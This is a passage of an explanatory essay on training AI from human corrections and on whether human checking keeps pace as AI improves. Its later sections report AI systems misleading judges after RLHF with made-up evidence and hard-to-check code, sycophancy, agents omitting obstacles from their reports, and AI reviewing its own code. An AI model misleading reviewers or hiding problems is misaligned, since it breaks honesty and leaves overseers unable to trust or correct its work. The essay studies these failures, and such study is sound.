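The basic learning algorithm, the *preference perceptron*, describes each result by a list of numbers, φ(x, y), called its features. It keeps a list of weights, w_t, with one weight for each feature. To score a result, it multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the products. It presents the result with the highest score, and after each correction it changes the weights:

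w_{t+1} = w_t + φ(x_t, ȳ_t) − φ(x_t, y_t).

Suppose the van program currently scores a route by subtracting 8 points for each hour of driving and 1 point for each late delivery. It presents a route with 5 hours of driving and 4 late deliveries, which scores −44. The user moves a few stops, so that the drive takes 5.5 hours but only 1 delivery is late. Under the current weights her route scores −45, which is why the program didn't choose it.

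Her route has half an hour more driving and three fewer late deliveries. The update therefore lowers the penalty for an hour by 0.5, to 7.5, and raises the penalty for a late delivery by 3, to 4. The original route now scores −53.5 and hers scores −45.25. The program will now give punctuality more weight on every route, although she has never said how much it matters and doesn't know the best route.

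#### The regret bound

The *average regret* is the average amount by which the system's results are less useful than the best ones. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that after T rounds

average regret ≤ (1/(αT)) × (ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξ_T) + 2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T).

The theorem assumes that some fixed list of weights, w\*, describes the user's real preferences. The length of that list, ‖w\*‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and R is the greatest length a list of features can have. If every correction meets the standard, the ξ terms are all zero and the average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/(α√T).

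In the proof, each update changes the weights by at most 2R. The change never points in the direction of the current weights, because the system had presented the result with the highest score. After T rounds, the weights therefore have a length of at most 2R√T. Each correction increases the dot product of the weights and w\* by exactly the usefulness it added, so the corrections can add at most 2R√T‖w\*‖ in total. Since each one closes at least a share α of the gap, the gaps add up to at most 1/α times that amount, and dividing by T gives the bound.

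Halving the bound takes four times as many corrections, and so does reaching the same bound if α falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Small corrections slow learning, but unlike poor demonstrations, they do not limit how well the AI can eventually perform. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no algorithm can beat the 1/√T rate in general, and *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) derives the same rate from a broader method for robots.

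In simulations, learning from small corrections worked better than the bound suggests. When the researchers reduced α from 1 to 0.1 in a web-search task, regret rose by much less than a factor of ten, because many corrections closed more of the gap than the minimum. Their study of students searching the web gives some evidence about real people. The researchers secretly reversed the order of the top ten results for about a third of the students and swapped the first two results for another third. Poor results made good pages harder to find but were also easier to improve, and the improved orders inferred from clicks were about as reliable in these two groups as in the rest.

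### Ten corrections, and three ways to get stuck

Suppose a draft is 100 points worse than the best possible one, and each correction closes a fifth of the remaining gap. After one correction the gap is 80 points, after two it is 64, and after ten it is

100 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 10.7.

The person has removed about 89 percent of the gap without seeing the best answer. The gap shrinks faster than the bound because all ten corrections apply to the same draft, and each keeps all the earlier gains. By contrast, a system that learns from corrections gets a new request each time and has to infer what the last correction implies for the new request.

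The calculation assumes that she can always improve the draft, but she may reach a point where she can't tell better from worse. If that happens after five corrections, the gap stays at about 33 points however long she works. α is then zero, and because the bound divides by α, it no longer guarantees anything.

Local repairs can also miss a better solution. Suppose the van's route crosses a river six times. Swapping any two stops makes the route longer, but doing all the deliveries on the north bank first would save an hour. If the user only ever swaps stops, she will conclude that she can't improve the route, even though she would recognize the better one immediately if someone showed it to her.

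Finally, an edit can introduce new mistakes. Suppose each correction closes a fifth of the gap, but its mistakes add 2 points back. Once the gap is down to 10 points, each correction removes 2 points and adds 2, so the gap stops shrinking. With α = 0.2 and every ξ equal to 2, the first term of the bound gives the same floor, 2/0.2 = 10. Better corrections would lower this floor, but more corrections of the same quality would not.

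### Experiments with language models

In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) built a system that learns from edits without changing the language model itself. After each substantial edit, GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the user seemed to want, such as "bullet points, brief". For a new document, the system looked up the descriptions from similar documents and added them to its instructions. Over 200 rounds of summarizing and email writing, this led to smaller edits than the alternatives the researchers tested. Users can read and change the descriptions, which they can't do with a model's weights. However, GPT-4 also simulated the user in these tests, working from a hidden list of preferences, and most of the edits were about style.

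*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extended the coactive bound beyond simple weighted features and used DPO to train models on edits. A stronger model made the edits. In one version, it wrote five answers and returned the worst of those that still beat the draft. In another, it rewrote only the end of the draft, sometimes just the last five tokens (words or pieces of words). Both kinds of edit improved the models.

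Tucker and colleagues also trained models on ordinary comparisons, in which the stronger model chose between two of the learner's own answers. GPT-4 then compared each trained model with the original. On summaries, it chose the model trained on corrections over the original 67 percent of the time, and the model trained on comparisons 56 percent. For a general assistant, the figures were 59 and 54 percent. One likely reason is that an editor, unlike a judge, can add something the model would rarely have written.

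The researchers also let the editor make mistakes. If none of its five answers beat the draft, it returned the best one anyway, and the learner treated it as an improvement. This happened more often as the drafts got better. By the end, over 35 percent of the edits to summaries and over 45 percent of the edits to the assistant's answers made the text worse. The trained models were still about as good as those trained on error-free edits.

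That is encouraging, but these bad edits did little harm because the editor always returned the best answer it had. The coactive bound depends on how much damage bad edits do as well as how often they occur. The experiment doesn't show what happens if an editor occasionally deletes a crucial clause or breaks a working program.

#### Combining the methods

The 2026 analysis by Misra and colleagues mathematically compares different ways of using an edit. They assume that the user has a probability of at least γ of turning any draft straight into the best answer. They also assume that she improves texts more often than she spoils them. For example, if the ideal model would write ȳ nine times as often as y, she changes y into ȳ nine times as often as she changes ȳ into y.

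Under these assumptions, editing reduces the distance between the model's answers and the ideal to at most 1 − γ times the original. A model that imitates the edits may never close the remaining distance, however many edits it sees. The guarantee for DPO doesn't include this remaining distance, but DPO may need many more edits if the drafts in the data are too unlike the answers the model needs to learn about.

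On a repair-only task, γ is probably close to zero, because some drafts will be too bad for the editor to repair. The theory then guarantees almost nothing for imitation, which is a good reason to treat such edits as comparisons.

Misra and colleagues tested this with a simulated user who edited 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails. A *thorough* editor fixed everything that conflicted with a hidden list of preferences, while a *partial* editor fixed only some of it. The table shows how much editing the thorough editor then did on the trained models' new drafts, as a share of their length.

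| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation did worse when the editor fixed only part of each draft, and with that editor it achieved almost nothing on summaries. DPO did no worse with the partial editor than with the thorough one, but on summaries with the thorough editor it was worse than no training. Models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they ran out of space. The researchers cut off the repetitions, but the method was clearly unstable.

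Training on both objectives at once gave by far the best summaries, but it helped little on emails with a partial editor. The last method in the table keeps the separately trained models and uses the size of each new edit to learn which model to rely on. It was never the best method, but it improved on the untrained model in all four settings.

Misra and colleagues analyzed the cost method in theory but didn't run it because it was too hard to implement. They left a study with human editors to future work. Their simulated editor had access to the full list of preferences, so even the partial editor could have made the repairs it left out. A person who fixes only what she can is likely to leave the hardest flaws, and a model trained on her edits might never learn to avoid them.

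### Training a judge first

The cost method trains a second model to judge drafts before improving the model that writes them. RLHF does the same, but with comparisons. The extra step seems pointless, since the judge can't add any information to the data it learns from, and the developers could have used that data to train the first model directly.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that training a judge first and then using it to train the model gives the same result as training the model directly on preferences, if the judge and the model can represent the same preferences and training finds the best solution. In practice, training a judge first usually works better, and researchers have found the same when the alternative was plain imitation.

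To find out why, they trained models to summarize Reddit posts. One group of models learned directly from people's comparisons, using DPO. For the other group, they trained a judge on the same comparisons. Each model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the judge ranked them, and the model learned to prefer the top one to the bottom one. Both groups used the same training algorithm and settings, but the models that learned from a judge wrote better summaries. Using the judge even improved models that had already learned all they could directly from the comparisons.

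Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of posts hardly helped, which suggests that the extra practice material was not the reason. The judge did not need a more varied set of comparisons either.

The explanation that best fits their results is that checking is often simpler to learn than producing, so a judge can learn from fewer examples. They illustrate this with a maze. A model can judge paths once it learns that good ones reach the exit without going through a wall, but to walk the maze it has to learn which way to turn at every junction. Once the judge is trained, reinforcement learning searches for behavior that the judge rates highly, and it can ignore any behavior that no simple judge would favor. Consistent with this explanation, a judge much smaller than the model that wrote the summaries picked the best ones nearly as well as a judge of that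 model's size.

This suggests how corrections could train a model to write programs that the corrector couldn't. From many edits, a judge might learn that loops should match the number of days and that every address should appear on a route. The model could then practice on thousands of programs that nobody has edited. But Swamy and colleagues used comparisons rather than edits, and only on summaries, where judging is fairly easy. A judge also can't learn about flaws that no editor noticed, so the model may learn to produce them.

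### Corrections and comparisons per hour of human time

Corrections are easier to collect than comparisons when a person would edit the draft anyway. A doctor has to fix a note before signing it, so recording the edit takes no extra time, while comparing two notes would. The saving is smaller if someone has to filter the edits first, although Jeong and colleagues used a model for this.

When developers pay people for feedback, the model has to learn enough from each correction to justify the time it takes. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this with AI-written answers to questions about images. These answers often mention things that aren't in the picture. Two answers can be hard to compare because one may get the time on a clock wrong while the other miscounts the people. Even if annotators agree on which is better, the model doesn't learn what time the clock showed. The answers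 also differ in wording and style, and the model may learn to copy those differences instead.

Yu and colleagues therefore asked annotators to rewrite only the wrong passages. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and between two and three corrected passages. About 41 percent of the corrections concerned objects, 20 percent positions and 17 percent numbers.

They then trained the model with a version of DPO that gives corrected words more weight. In a 60-word answer with 3 corrected words, counting each corrected word five times raises their share of the total weight from 5 percent to about 21 percent (15/72).

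Human annotators found nonexistent objects or wrong descriptions of objects in 33.6 percent of the model's responses before it was trained on 1,400 corrected answers, and in 21.9 percent afterward. Another model, trained on 10,000 comparisons, made such errors in 37.7 percent of responses. Errors of any kind appeared in 55.5 percent of responses from the model trained on corrections and 72.6 percent from the other model.

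This comparison overstates the benefit of corrections. The two models started from different base models. Yu and colleagues also trained their model on high-quality answers to questions about images and stopped cropping the training images, since cropping can remove an object that the text mentions. They report that both changes reduced errors.

These figures are also for the number of examples, not the time people spent on them. The rival used about seven times as many examples, so corrections saved time only if each took less than seven times as long as a comparison. Correcting a long answer requires a careful look at the picture, but comparing two can also be slow. Comparisons of short outputs can be much faster. In the backflip experiment, a person made a comparison about every four seconds, far faster than anyone could have corrected the robot's movements.

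It remains unknown how much a model can learn from an hour of corrections by someone who could not have done the work. Tucker and colleagues simulated their editors, and the time a model takes to edit isn't evidence of how long a person would take. Yu and colleagues' annotators were human, but they could see the pictures and could presumably have described them without a draft. The studies of monolingual translators and beginning programmers involved people with limited skill but did not use their corrections to train models.

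## What happens to correction as AI systems get stronger

A stronger AI makes fewer mistakes, but people may find a smaller share of those that remain. The finished work can get better or worse, depending on which falls faster. The formula for residual errors, e(1 − c) + n, gives how far the correction rate can fall before the finished work gets worse.

### The break-even correction rate

In Yamada's comparison of students editing two machine translations of the same text, the older draft had 31 major errors and the newer one had 10. Students corrected 78 percent of the errors in the older draft, which left 6.9 on average. Suppose that they added none of their own, so that n = 0. The newer draft would end up with just as many errors if

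10(1 − c) = 6.9,

which gives c = 0.31. The correction rate would therefore have to drop from 78 percent to below about 31 percent before more errors remained. It actually dropped to 68 percent. Even the weakest student given the newer draft corrected 40 percent, according to Yamada, which leaves 6 errors. If a later system made only 6 major errors, readers would be better off with its unedited draft than with the average edited version of the old one.

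This margin shrinks if people give the better system more to do. The students left 3.2 major errors in the newer translation, so translating 2.2 times as many texts would leave as many in total as before. Longer tasks have the same effect. An AI that makes one mistake per 100 lines of code averages 0.6 mistakes in the 60-line van program. If its successor makes one per 1,000 lines but writes a 60,000-line system for a whole delivery company, it makes about 60.

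The editor's mistakes also matter more as drafts improve. An editor who removes 24 errors and adds one has helped. But if a draft has only one error and the editor has a 30 percent chance of correcting it, an editor who adds more than 0.3 errors per draft will, on average, make it worse.

### Fewer errors can do more harm

The break-even calculation gives every error the same weight. If the errors left in the newer translation were on average more than 2.2 times as harmful as those in the older one, the newer translation would do more harm despite having fewer errors.

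The average harm per error can rise while total harm falls. This happens, for example, when a system stops making nine trivial mistakes but still makes one dangerous one. Yamada's results may be an example, since the two sentences that caused most of the remaining errors had also been the worst in the older translation. Total harm rises only if a stronger system makes new serious errors, or if flaws that people used to notice become harder to see.

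Training on human feedback could help or hurt here. Suppose an AI's drafts contain 10 obvious flaws and 10 hidden ones. People find 90 percent of the obvious flaws and 10 percent of the hidden ones, and they fix every flaw they find. In the second row of the table, training stops the AI from making the flaws that people found. In the third row, four of the obvious flaws become hidden instead of disappearing.

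| | Obvious flaws | Hidden flaws | Detection rate | Flaws left after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| Training removes the flaws people found | 1 | 9 | 18% | 8.2 |
| Training hides four of them instead | 1 | 13 | 16% | 11.8 |

Training improves the finished work in the second row and makes it worse in the third, but the detection rates are almost the same. The person would notice little difference, because in both cases the drafts look much better than before and she finds only about two flaws in each.

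### Training on approval

A model that learns from people's approval can earn it by being right or by looking right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people become worse at judging a model's work after RLHF. (They are a different group from the one that studied critiques of critiques.)

The researchers trained a small model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers. A reward model stood in for human judges. One version was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. The researchers also trained a model to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had checked programs mainly by writing two or three simple tests.

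Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests. The judges didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs accepted | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
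| Judges' error rate, before and after | 41% → 48% | 43% → 59% | 31% → 46% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 47% → 70% | 41% → 65% | 30% → 48% |

The models hardly became more accurate, so most of the extra approval was unjustified. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. People rejected 70 percent of the wrong programs before training but only 52 percent afterwards, even though they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests.

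After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and judges found the made-up evidence in them more convincing. The code in wrong programs was more tangled, so people relied on tests instead of reading it. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its judge wrote but only 27 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program was also wrong but passed 58 percent, and its simpler structure made the fault easier to find. The trained model also made fewer of the errors that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. The van program's loop had a fault of this kind.

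#### Problems with the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found a simpler explanation for much of the result. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could only reward arguments for sounding plausible. The model answering the questions saw only the start of each passage, which was not enough to work out the answer in about 87 percent of cases. Training could therefore teach it to sound plausible but rarely to answer correctly.

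A later experiment repeated the training with the general reward model but used a newer language model, whole passages and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, while in the original experiment it had stayed close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the passages were shortened again and the other changes kept, accuracy stayed close to 50 percent, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

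The critics did not repeat the study with human judges, and did not rerun the training on programs or with the task-specific reward. The original study's first author told them that the reward model saw no passages because the human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, since about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged dense code.

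The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, in which developers try to give a model the information it needs. It is better evidence about training with a judge who can't tell right answers from wrong ones, as when someone supervises work far beyond her ability. Even that match is imperfect, because a strong AI would often have the information to answer correctly, while the model in the experiment usually had no way to get it.

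Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and add that this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users rather than paid annotators. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives mathematical conditions under which people's preferences push a model toward a related failure, uncritical agreement with its users. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues that such changes can be sudden, with a model trained on a flawed reward jumping to a persuasive style that scores better instead of gradually approaching correct answers. But its example is the experiment with the general reward model, which Chandna and colleagues failed to reproduce.

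Training a model to need fewer edits has the same weakness, because people also leave a draft alone when they miss its flaws.

### Obstacles missing from an agent's report

A person may also miss a flaw because the AI never mentions what went wrong. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that its new models scored about the same as their predecessor on most tests of whether they behave as intended, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem in its section "Blocker Deception".

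Suppose an AI agent plans the van's routes and also collects its orders. The file with Thursday's orders is missing, so the agent uses last Thursday's and doesn't tell the user. The program runs, the streets are real and the routes are short. If the agent had reported the missing file, she could have sent it in a minute. Her repair rate for this flaw is close to 100 percent, but her detection rate is close to zero, so her correction rate is too.

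The van's user could understand the missing information if the agent gave it to her, unlike an editor who can't read the original of a translation. OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so the models can often report an obstacle when told to. The user can also ask for a list of the files the agent opened and check it against the files she expected. An automatic computer log is safer than a list the agent writes, because the agent could leave the same obstacle out of both its report and its list.

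Two tests of one new generation of models show that a model can behave better in most respects while giving people less information about what went wrong, but they don't establish a trend.

### More work than people can review

People can't correct flaws in work they have no time to read. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured how much extra reviewing AI creates, using records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all, assuming the two groups would otherwise have developed in similar ways.

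The August 2026 version of the paper covers 718 firms. After adopting AI agents, firms produced 30 percent more lines of code and 23 percent more pull requests. But the number of tasks they finished did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

Chen and Stratton updated the paper in November with data from 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports the new figures:

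| After a firm adopts AI coding agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +36% |
| Time from submitting a change to approval | +56% |
| Comments per change | +39% |
| Labor spent on coding | −23% |
| Labor spent on review | +43% |
| Finished tasks | +14% (borderline significant) |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Review labor grew about as fast as the amount of code, so reviewers seem to have spent roughly as much effort per line as before. Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams would approve the extra code without proper checks, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper. He thinks the delay shows that reviewers are catching bad changes and sending them back.

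The bug reports fit this view, but they are a crude measure. Users can't report security holes that nobody has noticed, and a firm that pays to analyze its engineers' work may be more careful than most. Firms will find it hard to keep adding reviewers, because people who already knew the code did 83 percent of the reviews. In Chen and Stratton's simulations, software output rises 58 percent by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and 341 percent if review speeds up as much as coding. Woodruff worries that this difference will tempt firms to approve changes faster without understanding them.

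A second study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar gap between writing code and finishing software. It examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and estimated that AI tools, up to and including autonomous agents, together raised the number of saved code changes by 180 percent but the number of projects by only 50 percent. Review may be one cause of the gap, but developers may also have split the same work into more changes or written code that nobody needed.

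*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers, in which 45 percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Most said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code, but 58 percent said they understand the intent of a change without understanding every detail. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if firms see review as a problem.

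In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the problem to grow. In their model, the cost of producing work keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of checking it depends on human time, so firms find it profitable to use unchecked work. So far, the firms in Chen and Stratton's data have mostly done the opposite and moved people into review. But those firms had programmers to move, whereas the van program's user has no colleagues who already understand the code and could help review it.

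### Losing the skill to supervise

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how engineers automate an industrial process because a machine controls it better than the operator does, then ask the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But an operator who no longer does the routine work gets out of practice, and the machine often fails in the most difficult situations. Bainbridge argued that the most reliable systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators would rarely get to practice.

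Doctors who look for growths in the bowel may have lost skill after they began using AI. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centers in Poland that introduced an AI tool to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. Before the tool was introduced, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards, that rate fell to 22.4 percent in the colonoscopies they still did without AI. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. If the drop does reflect lost skill, the doctors became worse at detecting problems, which is the skill a supervisor needs most.

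People who learn a job with AI may never develop the skill themselves. In an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar Python library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The experiment covered one short lesson, so it doesn't show how much people would catch up with more practice. Catalini and colleagues model a similar effect, in which firms automate the junior jobs where people used to gain the experience that makes them good at checking.

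Someone doing a repair-only task has less skill to lose, because she could never do the whole task herself. The van program's user corrected the loop because she knew how many days are in a week, and she won't forget that. But she recognizes a bad route because she knows the streets and talks to the drivers. After five years of sending out whatever routes the program prints, she may know the streets and the drivers much less well. There may also be fewer experts she could ask about the parts she can't judge.

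### What makes checking easier

Progress that makes an AI's work harder to check can also help people check it. A more capable AI makes fewer errors in its drafts, but it can also be a better critic. CriticGPT already found more planted bugs than experienced contractors did. With such a critic, people only need to be able to judge the flaws it reports, such as a missing street or an impossible heart rate.

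Critics help less when they share the author's blind spots. In the LeadDev survey, 47 percent of respondents said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review code the same agents wrote, which makes shared blind spots especially likely. Catalini and colleagues warn that checking AI with AI can create false confidence for this reason. In the survey, 74 percent of respondents said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags, which helps catch false alarms but not flaws the reviewer missed.

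#### Work written for the checker

Developers can also train a model to write so that its mistakes are easier to find. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues trained a strong model to solve school math problems so that a weaker model could check the solutions. They also trained the strong model to write wrong solutions that would fool the checker, and trained the checker to resist them. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the solutions the model wrote when its task was to be helpful rather than to fool the checker. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder for people to follow.

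These problems had known answers, so the researchers could tell which solutions to reward, but they would need another source of correct answers for work that nobody can judge. The experiment shows that a stronger model's work does not have to be less readable, and that developers can reward clarity as well as correctness. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained on real correctness, instead of a stand-in for human approval, misled people far less often when they were wrong.

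Many AI systems that do research don't yet provide what a checker needs. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 such systems in *Autonomous Research Agents*. They found that 83 percent came with published code, but only 38 percent came with the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result exactly, and the same share reported any method for checking whether a finding was new. Developers could often fix this without a more capable model by saving and publishing more of what the system did.

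#### Proofs that a machine checks

In mathematics, people no longer need to find errors in a proof if an AI writes it in a formal language such as Lean, in which a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 by Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis is a famous conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

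A proof assistant's kernel rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow. It would have rejected the first version of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at the gap that Katz found by reading line by line. Unless the kernel itself has a fault, a proof it accepts has no invalid steps, even if the proof is too long or too difficult for anyone to follow.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as a claim about natural numbers and forgets to require that the numbers be positive. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, so the claim is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI would fail to prove it, which would give people a reason to look for the mistake.

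A statement that is too easy is more dangerous, because the AI will prove it and the kernel will accept the proof. The Riemann hypothesis is about where the zeta function equals zero. That function has a simple formula that works only for some inputs, and it never equals zero at those inputs. A statement that covered only those inputs would be true and fairly easy to prove, but it would not be the Riemann hypothesis. A careful reader can miss smaller mistakes, such as forgetting that in Lean 1/2 equals 0 when both numbers are natural numbers, because division then rounds down.

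Checking a theorem's statement is much less work than checking its proof. The statement may be only a few lines long, and people can write it before the AI starts. They can test it on simple cases, derive known results from it and use Lean to list any assumptions that the proof relies on. Someone who could never prove the theorem may be able to spot and correct a mistake in its statement, which makes this a good candidate for a task where people can fix work they could not do themselves.

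Formal proof helps less when people can't state precisely what they want. A programmer could prove that the van program visits every address exactly once. But if nobody adds a rule about drivers' breaks, the proof can be valid even when the program schedules a ten-hour shift without one. Ding and colleagues contrast formal proofs with research in fields that have no formal checker, where people often have to rely on human judgment or another model's evaluation.

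### Where demonstration and correction stop helping

A person who writes 5 correct programs in 100 can't raise a model's overall success rate above 5 percent by demonstration, because of the cap on imitation. She could still demonstrate the unusual cases she handles better, but a repair-only task has few of these.

The limit for correction is usually much higher. Let p be the share of the AI's drafts that are right, a the chance that she fixes a wrong draft, and b the chance that she spoils a right one. After correction, the share that is right is

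p + a(1 − p) − bp.

This is higher than p, so she passes the draft test, as long as

p < a / (a + b).

If she fixes a quarter of the wrong drafts and spoils one right draft in 100, her corrections help until the AI is right about 96 percent of the time (0.25/0.26). If the remaining flaws become harder to correct and she fixes only 1 percent of the wrong drafts, that limit falls to 50 percent, which is still ten times the 5 percent at which demonstration stopped helping.

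Real editors can have much lower limits than 96 percent. The Finnish students who edited without the English original corrected the meaning of about 28 percent of the faulty sentences and spoiled about 17 percent of the good ones. At those rates, their editing would stop helping once about 62 percent of the sentences were right to begin with. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who questioned a chatbot corrected 37.5 percent of its wrong answers and rejected about 17 percent of its right ones, which gives a limit of about 68 percent. The chatbot was right 75 percent of the time, which is above that limit, so people made its results worse.

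People will probably be less likely to fix a wrong draft as the easy flaws disappear, but they may also spoil fewer drafts if they change only what they are sure about. Schwartz's editor did something similar by asking for help with 32 of the 241 segments.

If developers can run a program's tests before and after each edit, they can discard the edits that make it worse. Then b is effectively zero, and corrections can add information as long as the person correcting the AI ever fixes anything. Developers can filter demonstrations in the same way, keeping the 5 programs in 100 that work. But those programs probably solve the easiest problems, which a stronger AI can already solve, while a useful correction always starts from something the AI got wrong.

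Demonstrations have one advantage when an AI might mislead people. A person who writes a solution from scratch may do it poorly, but she doesn't see the AI's draft, so it can't persuade her that a wrong answer is right.

People can also use either method to tell an AI facts it could not work out through skill alone, such as that a bridge is closed this week.

### Will correction keep up?

The case that people will still be able to correct stronger AI systems is that a supervisor only has to remove more flaws than she adds. She can do this without understanding everything the AI does or finding most of its flaws. As AI improves, its drafts will have fewer flaws, and critics will get better at helping her find them. In mathematics and parts of software, machines can check the work completely once people have agreed on what they want. When she can't judge something, she can reject it and ask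 for a version she can check. The decisions left for her will increasingly be about her own aims, which she knows better than the AI does. Engineering firms have already shown that people can slow down and review more when AI produces more.

The case for no starts from the same calculation. Yamada's students left fewer errors in the newer translation because the machine had improved, but they corrected only 7 errors, down from about 24. As drafts approach perfection, human corrections remove almost nothing, and the quality of the work depends almost entirely on the AI. This is harmless if the remaining flaws are accidents that become rarer as the AI improves. But if training rewards work that looks right, or if an AI pursues something its developers never intended, the remaining flaws will be the ones people can't see. The AI may also be doing much more important work by then. People would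 see fewer corrections, higher approval and no rise in bug reports, as they would if the AI were working well.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether hidden flaws become rarer along with obvious ones. Researchers could test this by giving the same people drafts from successive models and identifying the natural flaws independently, for example by running each program on far more inputs than any reviewer would try. A falling detection rate is not a problem if people miss fewer flaws with each new model. But if they miss more flaws while the drafts look better, correction is failing.
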